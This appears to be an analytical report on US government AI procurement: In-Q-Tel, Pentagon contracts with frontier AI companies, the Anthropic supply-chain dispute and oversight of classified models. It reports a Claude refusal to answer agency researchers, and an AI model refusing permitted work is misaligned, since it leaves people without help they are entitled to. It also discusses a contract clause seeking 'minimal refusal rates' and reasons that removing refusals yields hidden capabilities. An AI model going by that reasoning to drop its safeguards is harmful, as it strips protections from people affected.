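In May 2026 In-Q-Tel's chief executive, Steve Bowsher, announced that it would make fewer, bigger investments. Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* lists autonomy, critical infrastructure and "contested logistics", meaning supply under attack, as key areas. About a dozen of In-Q-Tel's roughly 180 staff left or lost their jobs. Bowsher wanted technology to reach users faster and argued that the government should move much of its spending from traditional defence contractors to companies that build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems.

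The investments will still be small by the AI industry's standards. If In-Q-Tel put its whole income for the year to March 2025 into ten companies, each would get about $13 million. Fewer deals will give outsiders fewer clues than in 2020, when the firm was making 50 to 60 investments a year, but each deal should be a stronger sign of what somebody in government wants.

### Three companies, from investment to use

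Keyhole made software for viewing maps and satellite images. In-Q-Tel invested in the company in 2003 on behalf of what was then the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, and according to In-Q-Tel the agency was using the software to support troops in Iraq within weeks. The software must have mostly existed before the investment to be in use that soon, so In-Q-Tel can take credit for spotting it and finding it an important customer. Google bought the company, released the software as Google Earth in 2005, and turned it into a mass product.

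Palantir is a harder case. Press accounts usually put In-Q-Tel's early investment at about $2 million, compared with about $30 million from the co-founder Peter Thiel and his venture firm. In-Q-Tel's share was therefore about one-sixteenth of the combined total, close to Greenbacker's estimate. The money probably mattered less than access to CIA analysts, who tried early versions of the software and explained what was wrong with them. In-Q-Tel deserves a good deal of credit for helping Palantir get its first important customer, but much less for the company's valuation of $250 billion in 2025, when yearly revenue was still under $3 billion.

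The public record is less complete for Fiddler AI, whose software monitors other AI models for errors and unexpected changes. Its partnership with In-Q-Tel was announced on 6 May 2021, according to Intelligence Community News. In 2024, Sherwood News found Fiddler's website advertising the software for aerial drones, underwater vehicles and more precise targeting, but the advertising does not show that anyone had bought it for those uses. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial prototypes, has also named Fiddler as a supplier to a Navy project on target recognition for underwater drones. That is public evidence of military work, but it does not show whether any intelligence agency uses the product or whether In-Q-Tel helped Fiddler win the job.

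In-Q-Tel's claim to have made a difference is stronger for companies that other investors ignore. Peter Hadrovic, whose company makes a radio that fits over a back tooth, told German that it would not exist without In-Q-Tel's 2009 investment. Bounce Imaging makes a throwable camera that lets soldiers see into a room before they enter. It had about ten employees and $1 million a year in business before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, and it expected $15 million in 2025. Both accounts come from grateful founders, but it is plausible that few ordinary venture funds would have wanted such small markets.

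Hoyem said that 70% of investments across the whole portfolio reach a pilot and that about half are adopted. It isn't clear whether he meant half of all investments or half of those that reach a pilot, which would be 35% of the total. In-Q-Tel also claims to have passed about 500 technologies to the government. That figure doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because one company can supply several technologies and the claim doesn't show how many are still in use.

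### What a disclosed investment reveals

A disclosed investment is better evidence that an agency needs a capability than that it has one. In 2017 Greenbacker used three companies to illustrate what the agencies wanted from AI. Orbital Insight analysed satellite images, Primer summarised large amounts of text, and Celect predicted demand for retailers. Celect's engine had also "predicted" a rise in bad news about Ukraine's security in early 2014. The researchers ran that test after the Russian invasion, when they already knew the outcome, so it is weak evidence that the engine could forecast anything.

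Sherwood News found in 2024 that AI was the largest part of In-Q-Tel's publicly disclosed active portfolio. Sixteen of the AI companies, about 28%, sold infrastructure for hosting or running models, and eight sold tools for maps and remote sensing. The emphasis on infrastructure suggests that agencies wanted to run AI on their own systems, which fits with buying commercial models and adapting them. Another company, Behavioral Signals, claims to detect emotion, stress and intent in a person's voice. The investment suggests that an agency was interested in screening people this way, but it isn't evidence that the technology works.

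A work programme is a fairly strong sign of a specific need, because In-Q-Tel has paid to change a product for government users. If In-Q-Tel only bought shares, it may just have wanted to watch the company. In either case, In-Q-Tel has generally looked for technology that agencies could use within about three years, so an investment in 2026 may be a clue to plans for 2029.

Headlines that say the CIA invested in a company can name the wrong agency. In-Q-Tel's *Our History* lists partners that include the NSA, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, Cyber Command, Space Force and the intelligence services of Britain and Australia. Keyhole's software, for example, went to a mapping agency. In-Q-Tel usually doesn't reveal which customer a deal is for.

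### What the published list leaves out

In-Q-Tel announced its 800th investment in April 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that most of its investments were public but that hundreds were secret for national security reasons. If both statements are right, between 200 and 400 investments are secret, or a quarter to a half of the total. The secret investments are not a random sample, so their purpose can't be inferred from the public list. If 28% of the disclosed AI companies sell infrastructure, the share among the undisclosed ones could be very different.

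Secret deals don't necessarily involve secret technology. Yannuzzi wrote that In-Q-Tel would do only unclassified work at first and would avoid projects whose results the government would later classify. Its practice may have changed since then, but a product can still be public when its buyers are secret. Hadrovic, for example, can describe his company's tooth radio but can't name his customers. A company might also keep quiet for commercial reasons. Jackson (2000), in *CIA start-up will tough it out in commercial world*, noted that commercial customers might fear that the CIA had put backdoors in products it helped to fund.

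An undisclosed investment therefore most likely means that an agency is secretly using a commercial product or an adapted version of one. The amounts invested make a separate government model very unlikely. The absence of an investment is also weak evidence, because In-Q-Tel is only one of several channels. The CIA's *Technology Collaboration* lists it alongside the agency's own laboratory, its procurement office and two Pentagon organisations.

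Even the total that In-Q-Tel has invested is secret. German cites Fortune's estimate of at least $1.8 billion, which looks high if it means money paid to companies. The contributions reported from 2011 to 2025 add up to about $1.46 billion, and that money also had to cover staff and offices. By 2007 In-Q-Tel had received about $350 million and put only about $150 million of it into companies. The estimate could still be right if it counts profits that the firm reinvested.

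### Conflicts of interest and weak public accounting

Trustees of In-Q-Tel often come from the industries it invests in. In 2016 the Wall Street Journal found links between its trustees and the boards of companies it had funded, according to Sherwood News. Trustees who know the industry well are useful, but they may also own shares in a company that would gain from In-Q-Tel's money and approval.

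In-Q-Tel's tax filing describes its conflict-of-interest policy, which requires trustees, officers and employees to disclose a conflict and stay out of the decision. However, board members who have no conflict can vote to give a trustee a waiver, and the filing doesn't show how often they do. The latest filing also reports a $593,748 transaction involving a trustee, T. Schlein. The rules require this disclosure, and it is not evidence of wrongdoing, but outsiders have little information with which to judge the transaction.

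The public accounts are weakest on results. In 2001 an independent panel reviewed In-Q-Tel in *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence*. The panel thought the potential benefit to the CIA outweighed the risk, but it advised against expanding the model yet and asked for shared measures of performance. Twenty-five years later, nearly every public success rate still comes from In-Q-Tel or people close to it. According to its tax form, the firm also doesn't publish its financial statements, governing documents or full conflict-of-interest policy.

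Bowsher argues that In-Q-Tel should be judged by pilots and adoptions rather than profit. That is reasonable for a fund whose purpose is to equip spies, but it makes the missing evidence more serious, because outsiders can check profits more easily than secret adoptions. He adds that In-Q-Tel briefs agencies on companies it does not invest in, a benefit that no list of deals would show. A senior CIA technologist told him that he valued having "no surprises".

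Critics also object to the firm's pay. Bowsher received about $3.96 million in the 2025 filing, including deferred and other compensation. Sue Gordon, a former CIA officer who helped to start the firm, answered earlier criticism of a $2 million salary by saying that the head of Northrop Grumman earns far more. This is a weak comparison for a charity with about 200 employees, because Northrop Grumman is a much larger company with private shareholders. A better defence would compare the firm's pay with that of ordinary venture funds, which compete for the same people.

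### Other state investors

Other governments and parts of the Pentagon have copied or adapted the In-Q-Tel model. Government Executive's *Raising The Ante* (2002) reports that Congress ordered the US Army to reserve $25 million for a venture fund based on it. The later funds differ in what they offer companies, which changes what outsiders can learn from them.

| Investor | Founded | What it offers | What a deal can reveal |
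|---|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel | 1999 | Shares and paid development work | A need at one or more agencies |
| Libertad (Israel) | 2017 | Grants for research | Little, because recipients are usually secret |
| National Security Strategic Investment Fund (UK) | 2018 | Shares, and stakes in other funds | Broad interests of the British security services |
| Office of Strategic Capital (US) | 2022 | Mainly loans and loan guarantees | Supply chains the Pentagon wants to strengthen |
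| NATO Innovation Fund | 2023 | Shares, and stakes in other funds | Technology that many allies consider useful |

Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, set up Libertad to fund research at start-ups. Libertad offered up to 2 million shekels per project, about $570,000 at the time. It takes no shares and asks for a non-exclusive licence, so the start-up can still sell the technology to others. Outsiders learn more from Libertad's public calls for proposals than from its deals. In the first calls, the Mossad said directly that it wanted work on robotics, encryption and the automatic analysis of text.

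Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund began with £85 million and works through the state-owned British Business Bank. Like In-Q-Tel, it invests alongside private funds in products with both commercial and security uses. The National Security Investment Fund in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request has a similar name but is a separate proposal.

The NATO Innovation Fund has €1 billion from 24 of the alliance's 32 members, not including the United States. That is about €67 million a year over the fund's planned 15-year life, less than In-Q-Tel receives from the US government. One of its first investments was in Fractile, a British company designing chips to run AI models. Because so many governments back the fund, a deal like this is weak evidence of any one country's plans and almost no evidence of its secret programmes.

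The Office of Strategic Capital is the only one of the five with access to money on the scale of a frontier laboratory's funding round, although Chinese state guidance funds are also very large. The 2025 reconciliation law gave it $500 million to cover the expected cost of loans and guarantees, which could total up to $100 billion. Its first loan was $150 million to MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, to expand processing in California. Borrowers have to repay these loans, so the office needs companies with a real business, not just a useful prototype. A large loan for chips or data centres would be worth watching because it could add to the computing power available for military AI.

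## Reading the contracts between AI companies and the military

The Department of Defense gets frontier models directly from the companies that make them, under contracts much larger than In-Q-Tel's investments. Two sets of documents that became public in 2026 made these contracts easier to study. One came from a lawsuit by the news site The Intercept, and the other from Anthropic's lawsuits against the department. Both are good evidence of adapted models and undisclosed use. Nothing reported from them points to a separate government model, although a contract with a company would be unlikely to reveal one.

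### The July 2025 prototype agreements

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) names four companies that won contracts worth up to $200 million each: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Over two years, the companies were to build prototypes of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps.

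A ceiling is the most the department can pay, and the department may pay much less. Even the full amount would be $100 million per company per year, roughly what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. The agreements could pay for engineers and for modifying and running existing models, but not for a new frontier model.

The Decoder identifies the contracts as "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard federal procurement rules. The department uses them to reach companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. If a prototype succeeds, the law can let the department move to full production without a new competition. Outsiders then lose useful information, because a competition usually begins with a public description of what the department wants.

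The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and obtained more than 400 pages of AI companies' agreements with the Pentagon. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the pages cover the original deals and later amendments. The companies agreed to build tools for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

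All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision, under which the company and the department share data with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that under the terms, engineers are "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The terms commit the companies to close cooperation but don't show what the engineers have built.

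The companies also had to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to a passage of the article that the AI Now Institute reproduces. This meant telling the department what dangers to expect from unreleased models. The stated purpose in the contracts was "to avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, doubted the contracts' claims about how well the companies could make such forecasts.

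A department that already had a model beyond the public frontier would have less need to pay four companies to explain what the next generation could do. The forecasting clause is therefore some evidence against a secret lead, though not very strong. The office that wrote the contracts might not know about a special access programme, and a government with a better model would still want to know what everyone else was about to get.

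Officials blacked out much of the text before releasing it. The only contract they released for work on a classified network was OpenAI's, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts in September 2026. Redactions can protect prices and trade secrets as well as military secrets, so a blacked-out page is not a sign of a breakthrough.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

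Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a bomb. The models may refuse even a bomb-disposal officer with a good reason to ask. One of the released documents, an updated OpenAI contract numbered P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the final contract included this language.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, gives several reasons to doubt the denial. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate page that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version labeled P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI,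 the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.

OpenAI says the department proposed the clause in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. This is quite possible, because two drafts can have the same number and agencies sometimes release the wrong file. The denial is also specific enough that publishing the final contract would disprove it if it were false. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But even by OpenAI's account, the department asked for a model that would refuse less, which is the more useful fact for judging what the government wants.

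Removing a model's refusals can change what a user gets from it, even though the model learns nothing new. Suppose the public version of a model could write code to break into a certain kind of server, but refuses to. A government version with the same knowledge and fewer refusals would write the code. Outsiders who tested the public version would underestimate what the government had, even though nobody had trained a secret model. Removing refusals is probably the cheapest way for a government to get abilities that the public lacks.

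### How a commercial model gets onto a classified network

The most reliable public account of the process comes from the California half of Anthropic's legal fight. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists facts that neither side disputed. They are better evidence than most press reports, because two opponents with lawyers both let them stand. For Claude, the process worked roughly like this:

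1. The company gets a facility security clearance. Anthropic's, at Top Secret level, took 18 months.
2. The company gives a copy of the model to the department or to one of its main contractors.
3. The department and the cloud providers test the copy's security. They also give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people.
4. The department approves the model for operational use.

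Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. Once its model is in use, the company can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. To give users something better, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department then has to test too. Unless the department gets a model early or tests it quickly, classified users will get it later than ordinary subscribers.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, warns that the Pentagon may lack the data to check proprietary systems properly and that it has sharply cut department-wide testing of major weapons.

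Classified cloud systems need a higher Impact Level than GenAI.mil's Level 5. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The department's public cloud security guide has traditionally stopped there, but officials and vendors generally use "Level 7" for Top Secret systems. A high level means the department trusts the building, network and staff. It doesn't measure the model's ability, and the same model could run at all three levels.

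An adapted model can go unnoticed. In March 2025, the department began using Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic made for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic didn't announce it until that June. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed work that the commercial policy restricted, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Claude Gov gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic can't see them, and the monitoring can't block anything.

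In May 2026 the department signed agreements with more companies for its classified networks. Early reports listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle as the eighth. Only some of these companies are involved mainly for their models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle provide cloud computing, and Nvidia is best known for its chips.

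A company's signature in May didn't mean that its model was already in use on secret data. A Pentagon official said that some of the companies had active contracts while others had only agreements, with contracts to follow, according to the Miami Herald. The department didn't say what it was paying. TechSpot reported that Reflection, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not yet released a model.

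In the week of the agreements, hundreds of Google workers asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because harmful use could happen without their knowledge. Anthropic's inability to see prompts suggests that this concern was justified.

### Training on classified data

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 on a plan to train copies of commercial models on classified data. This would be new for language models. According to The Decoder, earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

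According to the published account, the department owns the data, but it's unclear who would own the trained model. Even if the company owned the model, it probably couldn't take it away. The weights would presumably be classified, so the company couldn't use them in a commercial product or move them to an ordinary data centre. The department would have the only usable copies, but it might still need the company's permission to give them to a competitor.

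Outsiders couldn't test the adapted copy, but they could get a reasonable idea of its general ability by testing the commercial model it was trained from. Those tests wouldn't show what information the copy contained about Chinese submarines, for example, or how well it could recognise one.

The need-to-know rule makes the plan harder to carry out. A model trained on material from two secret programmes might reveal one of them to a user cleared only for the other. The department could leave the most sensitive material out or train separate copies for separate groups. Training separate copies could eventually produce dozens of adapted models, with very few people aware of them all.

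It isn't clear whether the training has begun. In March the department was still discussing it. The May 2026 agreements don't show whether it has started, because a company can deploy a model on a classified network without training it on anything there.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

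Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to be used in combat without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a standard. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed with the limits.

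The department answered that the military decides how to fight and a supplier must not have a veto. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company creates operational uncertainty when it supplies something critical and reserves control over lawful uses of it. This concern is serious because "mass surveillance" is a vague term, and a commander would not want to learn mid-operation that the supplier defines it differently. The concern is a reason to buy from someone else, which the department was always free to do, but it doesn't explain why the department should also stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

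At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

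Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the contract and said "I think we are very close here". It is hard to believe he saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur. The email suggests the department still wanted the model quite badly.

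Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
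| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against this designation | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a risk. Michael's memo had warned of "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war, but the government produced no evidence of how the company could do either and largely gave up the claim.

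The Washington court had already declined in April to suspend the other designation. It did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority read the broader law as not requiring hostile intent, so it was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude might constrain a military operation.

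The majority's evidence was fairly thin. Its two main items, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), were that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The agency was almost certainly the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, so the incident is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

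The judges also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin had found that Claude can't be updated like ordinary software. Both points have some merit, because a replacement model gives a company a new chance to change how the system behaves, but the department tests each replacement before using it. The remaining risk depends on how good those tests are, which neither court could do much to measure.

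Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did require malicious intent. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Bloomberg Government reported.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Meanwhile, the department could still exclude Claude from its contracts, but contractors had to remove it only if instructed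 in writing.

### OpenAI's terms and the move to other suppliers

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. It said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. As written, these limits are close to the ones the department had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI differed mostly over what happens when the law permits something they oppose. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply anyway. OpenAI accepted the "lawful" standard and said that existing law and policy, along with technical safeguards, would protect its limits. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not neutral. Outsiders can't check who was right while so much of the contract is blacked out.

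The other suppliers have disclosed even less. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* mentions that one company's agreement required human oversight "in certain situations", without naming the company or the situations.

On 5 March the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but removing them took somewhat longer. In September Michael told Vincent that work on Maven had switched months earlier, and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. This wasn't a fair test, because the users may have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with an old Claude. A model on a classified network doesn't change until someone replaces it, and the department was unlikely to have installed a new Claude after March.

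The ban also doesn't prove that the government has stopped using Anthropic's models. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities", which leaves room for other uses. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding flaws in software. If those reports are right, part of the Department of Defense began using one of the company's strongest models only weeks after the secretary had declared the company a risk.

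### Are government users behind the public?

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026. AI companies often replace their best model more than once in that time. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the military version of ChatGPT began with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with other features to come later. Suggested uses included filling in travel forms.

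One anonymous official's claim to have done four hours' work in 20 minutes at home was a rough personal estimate, and the official blamed the difference on missing features rather than the quality of the model. Another official was much keener on the platform and refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. That shows the platform was useful, but not that it was as good as the tools the public had.

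These accounts are evidence against the department secretly having a better model in wide use, and so is its slow move to other commercial models after it fell out with Anthropic. If many of its staff used such a model, they would have less reason to pay for Claude themselves. Officials might have kept a better model out of ordinary offices to protect the secret, but then most of the military would benefit very little from it.

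The same accounts give almost no evidence about whether a small classified unit exists. Suppose such a unit had 200 people with access to a secret model. Even if they all used GenAI.mil too, they would be about one in 8,500 of its 1.7 million users. A reporter who interviewed 100 users at random would have roughly a 1% chance of meeting one, and that person would not be free to talk about the model. The reporter would hear the same complaints about slow government software whether or not the unit existed.

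Such a unit would more plausibly have an adapted commercial model than one the government trained from scratch, because adapting a model is much cheaper and the department already has contracts with companies that could help.

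## Finding out who can inspect classified AI work

A reporter would probably never meet anyone from a small classified unit, but some officials, legislators, auditors and judges have a legal right to ask about its work. Most of them can't repeat the secrets they learn, but some have to publish a version of their findings, and others give hints in letters, hearings and lawsuits.

### The classified benchmark and early access

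Trump's early-access order of 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409, gave the NSA a central role in judging unreleased models. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models' cyber abilities. One task might be to find a flaw in a copy of server software and write code that exploits it.

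A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting officials such as the head of CISA and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and the White House order does not require them to report to Congress or the public.

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, although most of the scheme is voluntary. In practice, they can't opt out once a model is on sale, because the NSA can get it like any other customer. To test an unreleased model, the NSA still needs the developer to provide access.

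Early access gives the government time to learn what a model can do before criminals and foreign spies have it. Officials can use the model to search their own systems for flaws and repair them. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and it could keep a newly found flaw secret for that purpose. The government gets the model at most 30 days before trusted partners do, but a flaw the NSA kept secret might stay useful for years. It might also lose its value within weeks, because others would soon be searching the same software with the same model.

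Some of the rules for this access have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed on White House meetings, reports that the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did. The framework covers only closed models, those whose weights the developer doesn't release. Officials also encouraged companies to share models nearly ready for release, not early versions. If companies do that, the government will get models weeks before the public does, but it won't learn much about the stronger models a laboratory may still be developing.

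### Restrictions before the framework was ready

The government began restricting frontier models while agencies were still writing the framework. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five Democratic senators, describes the first case. On 12 June the Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department cited an undisclosed security concern. Later accounts, which the senators don't attribute to anyone, described the concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

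OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration approved a wide release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The partners therefore had the model for at least 12 days before the public did. OpenAI announced the restriction, but nobody has publicly established which government offices used the model in those 12 days.

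The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that these interventions amount to compulsory licensing. The White House had said on the day of the order that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", as quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Both could be right, since a government can pressure a few leading companies without reviewing every new model. The institute is a committed critic of Trump, but its strongest evidence comes from OpenAI, which said it limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI had good reason to agree after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

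### The argument over secrecy

Agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, but the White House didn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official acknowledged the framework was unclassified but said this didn't oblige the administration to "broadcast" it to everyone. White House staff went through the text with invited companies on 4 August. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still described the framework as unpublished, and outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether allied governments could count as trusted partners.

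There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that an adversary could study a published benchmark to learn which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer could also train a model on the published tasks and get a high or low score that meant very little. But neither reason justifies keeping secret the rules for choosing trusted partners, the length of a review or how a company can challenge a decision.

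Many of the critics want to keep only the sensitive parts secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organised a letter from 28 organisations as different as Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have to withhold some portions, but asks it to publish the standards, structure and operating details. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes combining classified tests with a public threshold based on computing or capability, so that developers would at least know when to expect a review.

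The NSA sets the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the agency would have the expertise and access to catch its mistakes. The paper suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, because they have secure buildings and don't take money from the developers. This would protect the tests from company influence better than from government influence, since many of these centres depend on the Department of Defense for most of their work.

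Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the Department of Commerce, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. If the report is right, outsiders have also lost an official source of information on what published models can do. They need this information to judge whether a secret model is ahead.

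### The June memorandum and Mythos

On 5 June Trump issued a second directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the memorandum directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems agencies adopt must be reliable and controllable, and must operate within the law.

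The memorandum also directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies protect their data centres and AI technology. This could include joint testing and research, according to the Congressional Research Service. Government security specialists who worked inside a laboratory might learn more about its unreleased models than the NSA would from a 30-day review. But the memorandum suggests that the government will rely mainly on commercial models, and no reported part of it describes a project to train a separate government model.

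According to the April news reports that Judge Lin cited, the NSA was deploying Mythos before Trump issued either directive. Anthropic was then offering the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. If the reports are right, this is the clearest known case of a US agency using a frontier model that ordinary customers couldn't get. This is still consistent with early access, and Anthropic had publicly announced the model and its abilities, though whatever the NSA found with it would be much more secret.

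### What Congress can see

| Who can inspect | What they may see | What they must report | What usually reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence committees in Congress | Classified budgets and most special access programmes | Funding decisions, partly in classified annexes | Bills, hearings and letters |
| Leaders of those committees | The most restricted special access programmes as well | Nothing about those programmes | Almost nothing |
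| Intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, with some covert action limited to leaders | Funding decisions, mostly in classified annexes | Bills, some hearings and occasional reports |
| Government Accountability Office | Records needed for an audit, with limits on intelligence | Findings to Congress | Public versions of many reports |
| Inspectors general | Most records of their own agency | Findings to the agency and Congress | Summaries and redacted reports |
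| Courts | Evidence in a particular case | A decision, usually with reasons | Rulings and filings, sometimes redacted |
| Freedom-of-information requesters | Records that no exemption protects | Nothing | Whatever they choose to publish |

US law requires the Department of Defense to report on its special access programmes to the defence committees each year, with a description and cost for each. The department normally has to notify them 30 days before starting a new one. The defence secretary can waive the ordinary reporting if it would harm national security, and then has to inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee and defence subcommittee, about a dozen people at most.

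A waived programme could therefore be legal and known to Congress even if nearly every member would honestly deny knowing about it. The members who do know may not understand it well. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't properly assess a secret NSA surveillance programme because he couldn't consult his staff or a lawyer. A legislator who learned of a secret AI model under the same rules couldn't ask a specialist whether its test results were impressive.

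Members of Congress can sometimes hint at secrets they can't reveal. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, a counter-terrorism law. Two years later Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A strange, specific warning from a committee member deserves more attention than the same warning from someone without access to classified information, although outsiders may not be able to tell what it refers to until much later.

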